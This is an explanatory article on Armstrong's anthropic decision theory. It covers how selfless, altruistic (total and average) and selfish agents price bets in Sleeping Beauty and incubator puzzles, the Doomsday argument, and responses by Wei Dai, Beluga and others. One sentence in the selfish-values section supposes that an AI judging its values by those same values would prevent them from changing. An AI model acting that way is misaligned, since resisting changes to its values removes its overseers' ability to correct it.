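# Selfless, altruistic and selfish agents in Armstrong's anthropic decision theory

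## The betting problem and the types of agent

Anthropic decision theory is a proposal about how to act when you cannot tell which of several identical copies you are. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, put it forward in 2011 and revised it in 2017. Philosophers had mostly asked what you should believe in such situations, such as how likely it is that a coin fell heads when the toss decides how many of you there are. Armstrong asks which bets you should take, and the answer depends on how you value your copies. An agent that shares a goal with its copies, or adds their welfare to its own, should bet as though tails (the outcome with more copies) were twice as likely as heads. An agent that cares about average welfare should bet at even odds. Armstrong changed his mind about selfish agents, whose bets depend on how "selfish" is defined.

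### Sleeping Beauty and its two probabilities

One puzzle, the Sleeping Beauty problem, is enough to work out nearly all of the theory. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday and put her back to sleep that evening. If the coin fell heads, they never wake her again. If it fell tails, they erase her memory of Monday with a drug and wake her on Tuesday. Beauty knows all of this in advance, but when they wake her, they don't tell her what day it is. What probability should she then give to heads?

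Adam Elga posed the Sleeping Beauty problem in 2000, and Winkler, in *The Sleeping Beauty Controversy*, counts about a hundred articles on it. "Halfers" answer 1/2, since the coin is fair and Beauty always knew that she would wake. "Thirders" answer 1/3, since she might be in any of three awakenings, and only one of them happens if the coin lands heads. The debate continues. Ackermans (2026), in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, argues against the halfers by asking what Beauty should believe while she is dreaming.

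The philosopher Nick Bostrom devised a version of the Sleeping Beauty problem without the amnesia, called the incubator variant. A machine creates one person if a coin lands heads and two identical people, in identical rooms, if it lands tails. Nobody exists before the toss to plan for the people created after it, and the two people created on tails are separate individuals who may not care about each other. Armstrong treats the two versions side by side, but *Anthropical Motte and Bailey in two versions of Sleeping Beauty*, a 2023 post on the discussion site LessWrong, argues that they are dissimilar.

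The rival answers come from two general rules. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), Beauty keeps the ordinary probability of each world and then treats herself as a random observer within it. Heads therefore has probability 1/2, while Monday-with-tails and Tuesday-with-tails have probability 1/4 each. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), she treats herself as randomly chosen from all the observers who might exist. Her three possible awakenings then have probability 1/3 each, so heads has probability 1/3 and tails 2/3.

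Running the experiment many times and counting correct guesses does not settle the matter, because the result depends on whether you count awakenings or experiments. Armstrong answered a reader who suggested this method with the example of a biased coin that falls heads four times in seven. Over 700 runs there will be about 400 heads and 300 tails. If Beauty guesses tails whenever she wakes, she is right in about 600 awakenings and wrong in 400, as a believer in SIA would expect. Counted by experiments, she is right in about 300 and wrong in 400, which fits SSA. Both counts are correct, so choosing between them requires knowing what a correct guess is worth when Beauty makes it twice.

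### Why a probability does not fix the bet

In *Anthropic Decision Theory III* (2011), one of the LessWrong posts that set out the theory, Armstrong turned the Sleeping Beauty problem into a decision about buying a coupon. Every time Beauty wakes, someone offers her a coupon that pays £1 if the coin fell tails. Her break-even price, x, is the most she will pay for it. Her utility is linear in money, so each extra pound is worth as much to her as the last, and risk aversion doesn't affect her price.

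In an everyday bet, we could infer her belief from that price. Someone who thinks tails has probability 2/3 pays up to about 67p for such a coupon, and someone who thinks it has probability 1/2 pays up to 50p. Armstrong therefore calls betting at the first price SIA-like and betting at the second SSA-like, whatever the buyer believes. But Beauty has the same mind and the same information on Monday and Tuesday, so if the coin lands tails, she buys a coupon on both days or on neither. She has to decide whether to count one coupon or two.

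Decision theorists disagree about this in general. Causal decision theory recommends the act with the best effects, so each Beauty counts only the coupon she buys herself. Evidential decision theory recommends the act you would be most pleased to learn you had performed. Since buying is good evidence that the other copy buys too, each Beauty counts both coupons.

Suppose that she values both copies' winnings equally. If she uses SSA and counts both purchases, she breaks even when

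1/2(−x) + 1/2 · 2(1 − x) = 0.

If she uses SIA and counts only her own purchase, she breaks even when

1/3(−x) + 2/3(1 − x) = 0.

Both equations give x = 2/3. The extra copy on tails has to be counted once, either as extra probability (with SIA) or as extra money (with joint counting).

Of the other two combinations, SSA with only one's own purchase gives 1/2, and SIA with both purchases gives 4/5 because this counts the extra copy twice. A Beauty who acts on the 4/5 figure will buy at a price of 75p, for example, and lose 75p on heads and gain 50p on tails, an average loss of 12.5p per experiment.

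Armstrong illustrates the equivalence with a vote. All the copies must agree before a policy goes ahead, which they will because they are identical. If the policy is to buy a single coupon with shared money, a copy that uses SSA and takes full responsibility for the result finds the price x by solving 1/2(−x) + 1/2(1 − x) = 0. A copy that uses SIA and takes half the responsibility on tails solves 1/3(−x) + 2/3 · 1/2(1 − x) = 0. They again agree on the price, which is now 1/2. Armstrong concludes that the probabilities are slogans if two people profess different ones but always reach the same decision. He takes decisions as basic and treats anthropic probabilities as tools for reaching them.

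One reader objected that anyone who knows a rational agent's utilities can work out its probabilities from its bets. Armstrong replied that the bets also depend on a third quantity, the impact that the agent ascribes to its own choice, and that in these cases an observer cannot in general separate impact from probability. This seems right as a point about behaviour, but it will not persuade a philosopher who thinks that Beauty's belief can be correct or incorrect apart from any bet.

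The cancellation does not always hold. It requires the number of people by which SIA multiplies a world's weight to equal the number who share the responsibility, and these can differ when copies receive different information. A related problem affects evidential decision theory, which some halfers had adopted to avoid Dutch books, sets of bets that each look acceptable but together guarantee a loss. Conitzer (2017), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, constructs a Dutch book for a variant of the Sleeping Beauty problem and argues that evidential decision theorists accept it whether they are halfers or thirders.

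### What each type of agent values

The calculations above assume that Beauty values both copies' winnings equally. Armstrong classifies agents by varying that assumption, and his labels have narrower meanings than they do in everyday use.

A *selfless* agent cares about some goal in the world but not about anyone's welfare, including its own. It values money only as a means to that goal. Such an agent need not be nice. For example, a patriot who would sacrifice himself and his neighbours for the nation's glory is arguably selfless in this sense.

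An *altruistic* agent cares about everyone's welfare, including its own. An altruistic total utilitarian values the sum of everyone's welfare, while an altruistic average utilitarian values that sum divided by the number of people. The two rank every option the same way when the population is fixed, but they can rank options differently in the incubator variant, where the coin determines how many people exist.

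A *copy-altruistic* agent extends this concern to its copies, but not necessarily to anyone else. In Armstrong's example, Beauty would rather eat a chocolate bar herself than let Snow White have it, but does not mind whether she or Sleeping Beauty II gets it.

A *selfish* agent cares only about its own welfare, not about its copies' welfare. A pure hedonist would be a good example. Armstrong describes a selfish utility function as one written entirely in terms of an index, "me". He doubts that many people are selfish in this sense, but uses the description as a convenient approximation.

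Identical agents can be certain to choose alike and still have conflicting interests, because their preferences may contain indexicals, words such as "my" and "I" whose reference depends on who is speaking. Imagine two nationalists from rival countries who are alike in every other way and who both say "my country must win". They state their preferences in the same words, but only one of them can get what he wants. Two selfish copies of Beauty are in the same position when each thinks "I want that pound" and there is only one pound to be had.

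The 2017 paper replaces "selfless" with "non-indexical" because a goal such as "France must win" stays the same whichever copy holds it, whether or not the goal is noble. Even a thoroughly selfish person normally cares about her own future, but if she can be copied, it is unclear which later or parallel individuals that future includes. The 2017 paper therefore distinguishes psychological from physical selfishness.

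### The decision rule and where it came from

In anthropic decision theory, an agent first works out which other decisions are linked with its own. It then maximises expected utility as if it controlled all the linked decisions, using the ordinary probabilities of the worlds. For Beauty, those are 1/2 for heads and 1/2 for tails. She does not have to choose between SSA and SIA, and her utilities reflect her attitude to her copies.

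Decisions can match without being linked. Beauty and a stranger would each pick up a £20 note, but if Beauty left hers, the stranger would still pick his up. Beauty's copy would leave the note too, because their decisions are linked. Armstrong counts decisions as linked if the link holds once everyone concerned believes in it, and he shows how this test works with agents who are not quite identical.

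Suppose two agents are devoted to the same cause, but one also dislikes trading and suffers a private penalty of 5p if she buys. On tails both exist, while on heads only one does, equally likely to be of either type. The coupon costs 60p. If they think their decisions are independent, the trade-neutral agent expects 1/2(−0.60) + 1/2(0.40), a loss of 10p, and the other expects to lose 15p, so both refuse. If they think their decisions are linked, the trade-neutral agent expects 1/2(−0.60) + 1/2 · 2(0.40), a gain of 10p, and the other expects to gain 5p. Both buy, so their belief in the link was true. If they believe in the link when the coupon costs 66p, the trade-neutral agent expects to gain 1p and buys, while the other expects to lose 4p and refuses. Their decisions differ, so the belief was false and neither should have accepted it. Without it, both refuse.

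Several links can pass the test at once. If identical causal decision theorists all regard themselves as independent, that belief is also self-confirming, though usually less profitable. Agents who prefer different links would have to negotiate, a problem Armstrong leaves aside. He makes the practical claim that following the rule brings certain gains, but does not claim that it is the ideal decision theory.

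The rule is a form of updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed on LessWrong in 2009. An updateless agent sticks to the policy that would have looked best before it observed anything, considering all the worlds the policy affects. A puzzle by a LessWrong user called Psy-Kosh shows how updating can lead to a worse choice. Ten people want to raise money for a charity. A fair coin makes one of them a "decider" on heads and nine of them deciders on tails, and each person learns only whether she is a decider. If every decider says "yea", the charity gets $1,000 on tails and $100 on heads. If every decider says "nay", it gets $700 either way. Before the toss, "yea" is worth $550 on average and "nay" $700, so all ten would agree on "nay". But a person who learns that she is a decider can reason that tails is now 90% likely, which raises the value of "yea" to $910, and switch. Every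 other decider can reason the same way, and if they all switch, the charity gets an average of $550 instead of $700.

The updateless agent says "nay" throughout. Switching to "yea" repeats the error that produced the 80p coupon, because it counts the nine deciders twice, once in the 90% probability of tails and again when each of them takes credit for the whole donation. If each decider takes only a ninth of the credit on tails, "yea" is worth $110 and "nay" is worth $140.

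Dai had suggested a decision-theoretic treatment of anthropic puzzles on a mailing list in 2001. In 2011, Armstrong set out to find a new theory for agents who can be copied, merged or deleted. Three weeks later he reported on LessWrong that UDT already provided one, as long as the utility function specified how an agent regards its copies. He then published six posts on anthropic decision theory between 1 and 6 November 2011, along with the first version of the paper.

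The Future of Humanity Institute issued the revised paper as a technical report in 2017. Armstrong announced it in *Publication of “Anthropic Decision Theory”*, where he called the theory "basically a piece of UDT applied to anthropic problems" and said that it generally needs fewer and more natural assumptions than UDT. Armstrong (2021) collected the posts in *Anthropic Decision Theory* and added one on selfishness from the years between the two versions.

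The table gives the price that Armstrong assigns to each type of agent. The definitions alone do not yield these prices, so each one needs its own derivation.

| Type of agent | Break-even price of the coupon | Betting behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Selfless ("non-indexical" in 2017) | £2/3 | SIA-like |
| Altruistic or copy-altruistic, total utilitarian | £2/3 | SIA-like |
| Altruistic or copy-altruistic, average utilitarian | £1/2 | SSA-like |
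| Selfish, as the 2011 paper had it | £1/2 | SSA-like |
| Psychologically selfish (2017) | £1/2 | SSA-like |
| Physically selfish (2017) | £2/3 | SIA-like |

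## Agents that share a goal with their copies: selfless, total and average

### The plan Beauty makes on Sunday

The selfless agent's price is easiest to find on Sunday, while Beauty still knows what day it is. If her later selves buy every coupon at price x, her cause loses x on heads and gains 2(1 − x) on tails. Its average gain is

1/2 · 2(1 − x) + 1/2(−x) = 1 − 3x/2,

which is positive as long as x is below 2/3. On Sunday, then, she wants her later selves to pay anything up to 67p.

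To show that agents will keep to their earlier plan, Armstrong assumes a principle of consistency. If an agent has the same knowledge and preferences at two times, the earlier self never gives up anything of value to change the later self's decision. If Beauty violated this by betting at even odds once she woke, she would refuse the coupon at 60p, although on Sunday she expected buying at that price to earn the cause 10p. On Sunday she would therefore pay up to 10p to anyone who could force her to buy, so a person who foresaw the change could make money from her. A selfless Beauty also has a simpler reason to keep to the plan, since she wants the same thing on Monday as she did on Sunday.

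A commenter on *Anthropic Decision Theory III* objected that Beauty does not have the same knowledge on Sunday as she does when she is awakened. Suppose history contains a trillion person-days if she wakes once, and a trillion and one if she wakes twice. If she treats her present day as a random draw from all of them, finding that it is Sunday tells her almost nothing about the coin, because there is one such Sunday either way. Finding herself in an awakening favours tails by almost two to one. For readers who reject this reasoning, the commenter added a die that Beauty rolls each time she wakes. The chance that she ever sees a six is 1/6 on heads and 11/36 on tails, so seeing one also looks like evidence for tails.

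A reply in the same thread repaired the principle by applying it to a conditional decision, meaning a mapping from what the later self might learn to what she would then do. The die shows how the repair works. On Sunday, Beauty can ask what she should pay whenever she wakes and rolls a six. She has one chance of such a purchase on heads and two on tails, so she breaks even when

1/2 · 1/6(−x) + 1/2 · 2 · 1/6(1 − x) = 0.

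The sixths cancel and x is 2/3 again, as it would be for any other roll. The repair makes the principle more demanding. The original version applied only to selves who knew the same things, but now Beauty must keep to her plan after learning something new, which critics of updateless reasoning refuse to do.

### The incubator, where nobody plans ahead

The agents in the incubator problem have no earlier self who could plan their decisions in advance, so in 2011 Armstrong used an outside copy instead. He assumed that if several identical agents have the same knowledge and preferences, another copy with the same information would never give up anything of value to change their decisions. He expected some readers to doubt that adding or removing a copy makes no difference, so he offered an equivalent assumption that the agents decide as a single agent would if it controlled all their choices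 at once.

In the 2017 paper Armstrong relies instead on a principle of "irrelevant outside details", under which facts outside the experiment should not change the agents' decisions unless those facts affect the agents' utilities. A planner who exists before the toss and plays no part afterwards is one of these details. Once we add her, the selfless agents in the incubator face the same problem as Beauty and pay the same 2/3.

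This step holds in both versions of Sleeping Beauty because a selfless agent's price is the same in each, even after a clue. In the simulations in *Anthropical Motte and Bailey in two versions of Sleeping Beauty*, a Beauty who learns that it is Monday should still give heads probability 1/2, while a person in the incubator who learns that she is in Room 1 should raise it to 2/3. But a selfless agent who buys only on Monday, or only in Room 1, buys one coupon whether the coin lands heads or tails, so she should pay up to 1/2 in either version. The difference between the simulations comes from picking one of the two people created on tails to be "me", and a selfless agent's goal does not depend on who that is.

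### Adding welfare and averaging it

An altruistic total utilitarian uses the same equation as the selfless agent, but for a different reason. If the coin lands tails, two people each gain 1 − x, and she adds their gains, whereas the selfless agent counts only the money that reaches the cause.

A selfless agent and a total utilitarian can price the same bet differently. Armstrong imagines a selfless Beauty who receives her winnings as textbooks, which she must read at once, and who will use the knowledge for her cause a week later. If the coin falls tails, the drug erases what she learned on Monday. She then keeps the knowledge from only one of the two sets of books, so her price falls to 1/2. A total utilitarian who cared about the pleasure of reading would count both days and still pay 2/3. A selfless agent therefore pays the thirder's price only when the gains from both days count toward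 her cause.

Copy-altruism is enough to reach the total utilitarian's price, because only Beauty's copies buy coupons and nobody else's welfare depends on the decision.

For the average utilitarian, Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic Decision Theory IV*, considers an incubator in a universe that contains nobody else. On heads the only person loses x. On tails each of the two people gains 1 − x, so the average gain is also 1 − x. The break-even price solves

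1/2(−x) + 1/2(1 − x) = 0,

which gives x = 1/2. The second winner raises the total but leaves the average where it was. For the version with amnesia, Armstrong supposes that Beauty takes her winnings as chocolate, eats it immediately and values the memory of it a week later. On tails she eats chocolate twice but remembers it once.

This calculation averages within each world, then takes the expectation across worlds. Gustafsson and Spears (2023), in *Ex-Post Average Utilitarianism Can Be Worse for All Affected*, distinguish this "ex-post" method from an "ex-ante" one, which first finds each possible person's expected welfare, given that the person exists, and then averages those expectations. The ex-ante method gives a different price in the incubator. If the person created on heads and the two created on tails are three different possible people, their expected gains are −x, 1 − x and 1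 − x, and the average is zero at x = 2/3. If the person created on heads would also have been one of the two on tails, the price is 3/4.

Agents following Armstrong's rule maximise expected utility, so they must use the ex-post method. Gustafsson and Spears show that an ex-ante averager can violate expected utility theory by preferring a prospect whose average welfare is lower whether the coin lands heads or tails.

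But they also find a fault in the ex-post method. Suppose a fair coin decides whether Ann exists alongside Bob, and Ann's welfare is 1 whenever she exists. In the first prospect, Bob gets 1 if Ann exists and 7 if she does not. In the second, he gets 9 if she exists and 1 if she does not. The second is better for Bob and makes no difference to Ann, yet the expected average is 4 in the first and 3 in the second, because Ann's presence halves the weight of Bob's 9. Ex-post averagers always give a benefit less weight in a world with more people, which explains both their even-odds betting and the stranger behaviour below.

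### Outsiders and the reference class

The average utilitarian's price of 1/2 depends on the universe being otherwise empty. Suppose that it also contains Ω outsiders, who exist whichever way the coin falls and never bet. If the average utilitarian counts them too, buying changes average welfare by −x/(1 + Ω) on heads and by 2(1 − x)/(2 + Ω) on tails. Setting the expected change to zero gives

x = (2 + 2Ω)/(4 + 3Ω).

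| Outsiders (Ω) | Break-even price |
|---|---|
| 0 | £0.500 |
| 1 | £0.571 |
| 10 | £0.647 |
| 100 | £0.664 |

The price tends to 2/3 as the number of outsiders grows. One more person makes little difference to the size of a large population, so the two gains on tails nearly add together, as they do for a total utilitarian. A copy-altruistic average utilitarian ignores the outsiders, so still pays 1/2.

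Armstrong compares this effect to a familiar difficulty with SSA. To use SSA you have to choose a reference class, the set of observers from which you regard yourself as a random pick, and as the class grows, SSA's answers in small experiments approach those of SIA. In this case the match is exact. Suppose that Beauty uses SSA with a reference class that includes the outsiders. Before she learns that she is one of the Beauties, the chance that she is one is 1/(1 + Ω) on heads and 2/(2 + Ω) on tails. Once she learns it, her probability for tails becomes

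[2/(2 + Ω)] / [1/(1 + Ω) + 2/(2 + Ω)] = (2 + 2Ω)/(4 + 3Ω),

the same as the average utilitarian's price.

So the average utilitarian faces a form of the reference-class problem, because they must choose whose welfare to average. This is arguably an improvement on SSA, because two people can care about different groups without either being mistaken. Believers in SSA need a reason to think that one class is correct, and nobody has found a generally accepted one.

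Tarsney and Thomas (2024) prove a much more general result in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*. When a large enough population is unaffected by a choice, average utilitarians come to agree with critical-level utilitarians, who add up how far each person's welfare exceeds a fixed level, in this case the average welfare of the unaffected population. Buying a coupon does not change who exists, so the critical level cancels in Armstrong's problem and only the total winnings matter.

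Tarsney and Thomas also argue that the real unaffected population is enormous, because it includes past people and animals. In *Average Utilitarianism Implies Solipsistic Egoism*, Christian Tarsney conservatively estimates that 6.6 × 10¹⁸ mammals have lived since the extinction of the dinosaurs. An average utilitarian who counted them all would pay a price for the coupon that differed from 2/3 by far less than a penny. On the real Earth, then, only agents who average over their copies alone, or over some other very small group, would pay the halfer's price.

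### The Doomsday argument

The Doomsday argument is the best-known consequence of SSA. If humanity dies out fairly soon, we were born at an ordinary point in its history, but if trillions of people are still to come, we were born surprisingly early. Supporters conclude that early extinction is much more likely than we would otherwise think.

Suppose, for example, that there will be 200 billion humans in total if humanity dies out and ten times that if it survives, that the two outcomes are equally probable, and that we know we are among the first 200 billion. A random human is certain to be that early if humanity dies out but has a 1/10 chance of it if humanity survives, so the probability of survival falls from 1/2 to 1/11. Olum (2000), in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, defends a reply that Dieks first discussed, that each of us is also much more likely to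 exist at all if humanity is long-lived. In this example we are ten times more likely to exist, which restores the probability of survival to 1/2, the probability under SIA.

Since average utilitarians bet like believers in SSA, they should have a Doomsday argument too. In the 2011 paper, Armstrong could produce one only for odd agents who were selfish towards their own generation but selfless about humanity's survival. Asking how much an average utilitarian would give up to prevent extinction is a poor test for such an argument, because the answer depends mainly on whether future people would be happier than average, as Armstrong explained in *Doomsday argument for anthropic decision theory* (2015).

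The 2017 paper avoids this difficulty with two coupons that have no effect on humanity's survival. One pays £1 if an event X happens, and X guarantees that humanity survives. The other pays £1 if Y happens, where Y has the same probability p as X but is independent of it. Let Ω now stand for the total human population if humanity survives, and ω for the smaller population if it does not. An average utilitarian divides each payout by the population of the world in which she receives it, so the coupons are worth

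X: p/Ω

Y: p[p/Ω + (1 − p)/ω].

With p = 1/2, ω = 1 and Ω = 10 (in units of, say, 200 billion people), the coupon on X is worth 0.05 to her and the coupon on Y is worth 0.275. The two events are equally likely, but she values the coupon on Y five and a half times as highly because the coupon on X pays out only in the world with the larger population, where £1 adds little to the average.

In *The Doomsday argument in anthropic decision theory* (2017), Armstrong works out what an observer would infer about her beliefs if he mistook her for a total utilitarian. From her bets on survival he would calculate a probability of

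(p/Ω) / [(1 − p)/ω + p/Ω],

which is 1/11 in this example, the same as the Doomsday argument's answer. Her bets on events unconnected with survival would reveal their ordinary probabilities. But she believes throughout that survival has probability 1/2. A total utilitarian with the same belief would be indifferent between X and Y, and Armstrong concludes that the preference for Y is a quirk of averaging and that the risk of extinction has not gone up.

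The preference appears even when nobody is uncertain about who or when she is, which is good evidence for this reading. In the 2015 post, each generation can consume a resource or save it for the next, which may never exist. Suppose the next generation has a 50% chance of existing, the resource grows two and a half times if saved, and another generation would multiply the number of humans who have ever lived by 1.5. A total utilitarian saves, since 0.5 × 2.5 is 1.25, which is more than 1. An average utilitarian divides this by 1.5, gets about 0.83, and consumes. She acts as though she feared the future more, even though she knows exactly which generation she belongs to. Adding linked decisions across generations can strengthen or weaken the effect.

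Tarsney reached a similar conclusion without using copies or birth ranks. His average utilitarian, Ava, gives a one-in-a-billion probability to solipsism, the hypothesis that she is the only being with welfare. If solipsism is false, she thinks there are 10¹⁸ such beings. She can take one unit of welfare for herself or give a thousand units to each of a thousand others. The selfish option has about a thousand times the expected value, because in a population of one her unit raises the average by a whole unit. Less exotic hypotheses have the same effect. If Ava is 99% confident that the universe will eventually contain 10⁵⁰ beings with welfare, but gives a 1% chance to its containing only 10²⁰, she should base her choices almost entirely on the possibility of the smaller population.

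*Saving average utilitarianism from Tarsney*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes SIA as a solution. SIA gives extra weight to populous worlds, which would cancel the average utilitarian's division by population. In the coupon example, SIA gives survival a probability of 10/11, so both coupons are worth 1/11. Armstrong's agents cannot use this solution because they must use the ordinary probabilities.

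A large enough population of outsiders also nearly removes the preference for Y. If the average utilitarian includes past animals in her average, and they outnumber the smaller human population by a thousand to one, Y is worth less than half a per cent more to her than X. Her apparent fear of doom therefore depends on whom she averages over, just as the original Doomsday argument depends on the reference class. The fear would return if the future population could be vast even compared with the past one.

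A kind of doomsday argument also applies to total utilitarians, which Armstrong adapts from an argument by Katja Grace. Something seems to stop the universe from filling with life, and this "Great Filter" may lie in our evolutionary past or in our future. Suppose that the two are equally likely. If the filter is ahead, nine civilisations have reached our stage, but if it is behind us, only ours has. Each can pay for protection against a future filter. If our civilisation considered only itself, it would pay up to half of what the protection would be worth if the filter were ahead. A total utilitarian who links her decision with the others' would pay up to nine tenths, because nine civilisations benefit if the filter is ahead and only one wastes its money if it is not. She acts as if she were 90% sure that the filter is ahead, although she still gives that a probability of 50%.

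This is a reply to anyone who would treat such bets as evidence of danger, but less clearly a reply to someone who accepts the Doomsday argument as a claim about what to believe. A commenter on *Anthropic paradoxes transposed into Anthropic Decision Theory* (2018), a later post by Armstrong, pointed out that the original argument is a Bayesian update on our birth rank and doesn't depend on whether anyone prefers totals or averages. Believing that doom is near differs from betting on it for strategic reasons. The coupon example supports the commenter's point because it doesn't involve birth rank. The average utilitarian reaches 1/11 by a different route, so that result cannot show a mistake in the Doomsday argument's own reasoning.

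In reply to a similar objection in the same discussion, Armstrong said that anthropic probabilities have no meaning by themselves. To give them meaning through penalties for wrong predictions, we must decide whether to add the copies' penalties, which leads to SIA, or average them, which leads to SSA.

This reply is stronger than it first appears when applied to the Doomsday argument. The same number of early humans predict humanity's future whether or not humanity survives. If we penalise only their errors, they do best by giving survival a probability of 1/2, whether we add the penalties or average them. We get 1/11 only if we average over all humans, including later ones who never made the prediction, because the early humans' errors then count for less if humanity survives. A defender of the Doomsday argument would have to justify giving those errors less weight or, more plausibly, deny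 that penalties determine what a probability means.

Armstrong accepts this kind of reasoning in ordinary cases. A commenter on *The Doomsday argument in anthropic decision theory* imagined not knowing how many months there are in a year. The commenter was born in the ninth month and so estimated that there were about 18, which is not far off. Armstrong agreed that such reasoning works when the priors are fixed and you know what you are updating on. But SSA and SIA agree about the months, because a longer year would not have created more people. Their original dispute is over whether the extra people in a longer human history should offset our early birth rank, and the coupon prices do not settle it.

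## Selfish agents and their two answers

### Copies that want different things

Armstrong's consistency principle covers only agents with the same preferences, so it cannot determine what price a selfish agent should pay. Each selfish copy wants money for herself and might well pay to change another copy's decision if she would gain from it.

In the incubator variant, these conflicts arise between separate people. For the amnesia version, Armstrong supposes that Beauty is a hedonist who discounts the future so heavily that on Monday she hardly cares what happens to her on Tuesday.

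Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, derived a price for the selfish agent by comparing her with an average utilitarian in an otherwise empty universe. If a selfish Beauty buys the coupon for x, she loses x on heads and gains 1 − x on tails, and her copy's purchase makes no difference to her. The average utilitarian has the same loss and gain after averaging. The two agents also face the same worlds with the same probabilities and the same linked choice. Armstrong proposed that agents who know all this should decide alike, a principle he called "isomorphic decisions" in 2011 and "irrelevant inside details" in 2017. On this principle, the selfish agent pays 1/2 because the average utilitarian does.

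The LessWrong user Manfred tried to find counterexamples to this equivalence, starting with a selfish version of Psy-Kosh's charity problem in which the deciders keep the money. "Yea" pays $100 to the single decider on heads and $1,000 to each of the nine deciders on tails, while "nay" pays every decider $700. Before learning whether she is a decider, a selfish participant expects $455 from "yea" and $350 from "nay". Armstrong pointed out that an altruist who averages the payments over all ten people gets the same figures, which Manfred had thought would differ.

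Manfred's next example did more damage. Toss a second coin after the first, and let one person exist after heads-heads, nobody after heads-tails, and one person after either result that begins with tails. There are still three equally likely people, one who would lose x and two who would gain 1 − x. But an average utilitarian now breaks even when

1/4(−x) + 1/4(0) + 1/2(1 − x) = 0,

which gives x = 2/3. Manfred concluded that the principle was false as stated, because splitting the people between worlds had changed the price. Armstrong answered that an averager obviously cares who else is in her world, and he tightened the principle. Two situations now had to have the same setup, meaning the same worlds with the same probabilities and the same number of people in each. This disposes of the counterexample, though the same equation came back three years later as an argument about selfish agents.

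### Learning which room she is in

Wei Dai doubted the result for a different reason. In the incubator, if the coin lands heads, the machine creates only one person and puts her in Room 1. Suppose we tell a selfish person that she is in Room 1. How much should she pay for a ticket that pays £1 if the coin landed heads?

Armstrong gave two answers. Before she knows her room, she can consider what to pay if she turns out to be in Room 1. On heads she is certain to be there and gains 1 − x. On tails she has a half chance of being in Room 2 and paying nothing, so she expects to lose x/2. She breaks even when

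1/2(1 − x) + 1/2(−x/2) = 0,

at x = 2/3. But once she learns that she is in Room 1, she can no longer hope to escape paying on tails. She now solves 1/2(1 − x) + 1/2(−x) = 0 and will pay only 1/2. Armstrong's explanation is that the news changes her preferences as well as her information. On tails she used to value the average of what happens in the two rooms, and now she values only what happens in Room 1.

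This makes her easy to exploit. Suppose she agrees in advance to buy the ticket for 65p if she is in Room 1, expecting to gain a little over 1p from the deal. When she learns that she is in Room 1, she values the ticket at 50p and sells it back for 52p. She has lost 13p whichever way the coin fell, with no offsetting gain to a copy in Room 2. She can avoid this by keeping to her earlier commitment and valuing the ticket at 2/3, as an average utilitarian who counted both rooms would throughout.

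Wei Dai argued the point further with an example that involves no copying. Someone tosses a coin in private, then tells 99 people the true result and one person the opposite. If you hear "heads", you should surely pay almost 99p for a ticket that pays £1 on heads. But suppose a selfish agent should decide like an average utilitarian who averages over the people she might be, here those who heard "heads". If each of them buys a ticket for £x, they gain £(1 − x) on average if the coin fell heads, and the one misinformed person loses £x if it fell tails, so the agent would pay at most 50p. Such an agent would ignore any evidence that did not rule out a world altogether. In an infinite universe, where every possible observation happens somewhere, she would never update on anything.

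Armstrong replied that averaging over all hundred people gives 99p. He added that anyone who averages only over those who heard "heads" must take into account that hearing "heads" was much more likely if the coin fell heads. That seems right, but the same adjustment undermines his second answer about Room 1. A selfish person is certain to be in Room 1 if the coin fell heads, but has only a half chance of being there if it fell tails. If she takes this into account, her probability for heads rises to 2/3 when she learns she is in Room 1, and she pays 2/3 for the ticket, as she planned.

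In *Where do selfish values come from?*, Wei Dai treats this as a general difficulty and describes three ways to design a selfish agent. The agent could value its own perceptions, such as a reward signal. It could have a fixed goal that identifies it by a detailed description. Or it could start by caring about everyone and, with each observation, stop caring about anyone who has not observed the same thing. Beauty does something like the third when she learns that she is in Room 1 and stops caring about Room 2.

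Agents that value their perceptions, or narrow their concern as they learn, have reason to change themselves. In an example from the comments, an egoist is about to be copied, and one copy will then choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two for the other copy. Before the copying, the egoist wants that copy to choose the two units for the other, but afterwards the copy wants the one unit for itself. An agent whose goal contains a fixed description of itself avoids this reversal, but nobody is born with a detailed self-description in the brain. One commenter replied that a pointer would be enough, much as a computer can find data by its position on a disk. But a pointer fails after copying, because the same pointer picks out a different person in each copy.

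It is also unclear what someone with selfish values should do on noticing this. An AI that judged its values by those same values would prevent them from changing further. A human might decide that narrowing their concern had been a mistake and try to undo it. Wei Dai observes that a person who undid all of it, returning to the values they had before their first observation, would no longer be selfish.

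### The gnome in the cell

In *Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents*, Beluga (2014) looked for someone who could set the price in the incubator before the coin toss. A benevolent creator could do this for utilitarians because it could share their goal, and it would reach the same prices as Armstrong. It could not do this for selfish people because their goals conflict.

Beluga therefore imagined a gnome in each of two cells before the coin toss. On heads, a human appears in one cell, and on tails, one appears in each. Each gnome adopts the goal of any human who appears in its cell. A human is certain to appear there on tails but has only a half chance on heads, so a gnome that sees one raises its probability for tails from 1/2 to 2/3. This is ordinary Bayesian updating, because the gnome would have existed either way. If its human pays x, the human gains 1 − x with probability 2/3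 and loses x with probability 1/3, so the gnome recommends paying up to 2/3. Beluga saw no reason for a selfish human to ignore this advice.

Utilitarians, however, should ignore this update. For a total utilitarian, a gnome that updates solves 1/3(−x) + 2/3 · 2(1 − x) = 0 and recommends a price of 4/5, but the correct price is 2/3. For an average utilitarian, it recommends 2/3, but the correct price is 1/2.

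In the comments on *Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents*, a reader called lackofcheese traced the error to the gnome whose cell stays empty. Before the toss, each gnome has a 1/4 chance of being that gnome. A total utilitarian in its position would still mind that the human next door was losing x, so the full calculation is

1/4(−x) + 1/4(−x) + 1/2 · 2(1 − x) = 0,

and x = 2/3. A gnome that starts to care only when it sees a human leaves out the first term and arrives at 4/5. The same omission raises the average utilitarian's price from 1/2 to 2/3.

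For a selfish human there is nothing to omit. If she does not exist, she has no interests for the gnome to adopt. So lackofcheese could do without the update and calculate everything from before the toss:

1/4(0) + 1/4(−x) + 1/2(1 − x) = 0.

The price is again 2/3. This is also the equation for Manfred's average utilitarian, with an empty cell in place of an empty world.

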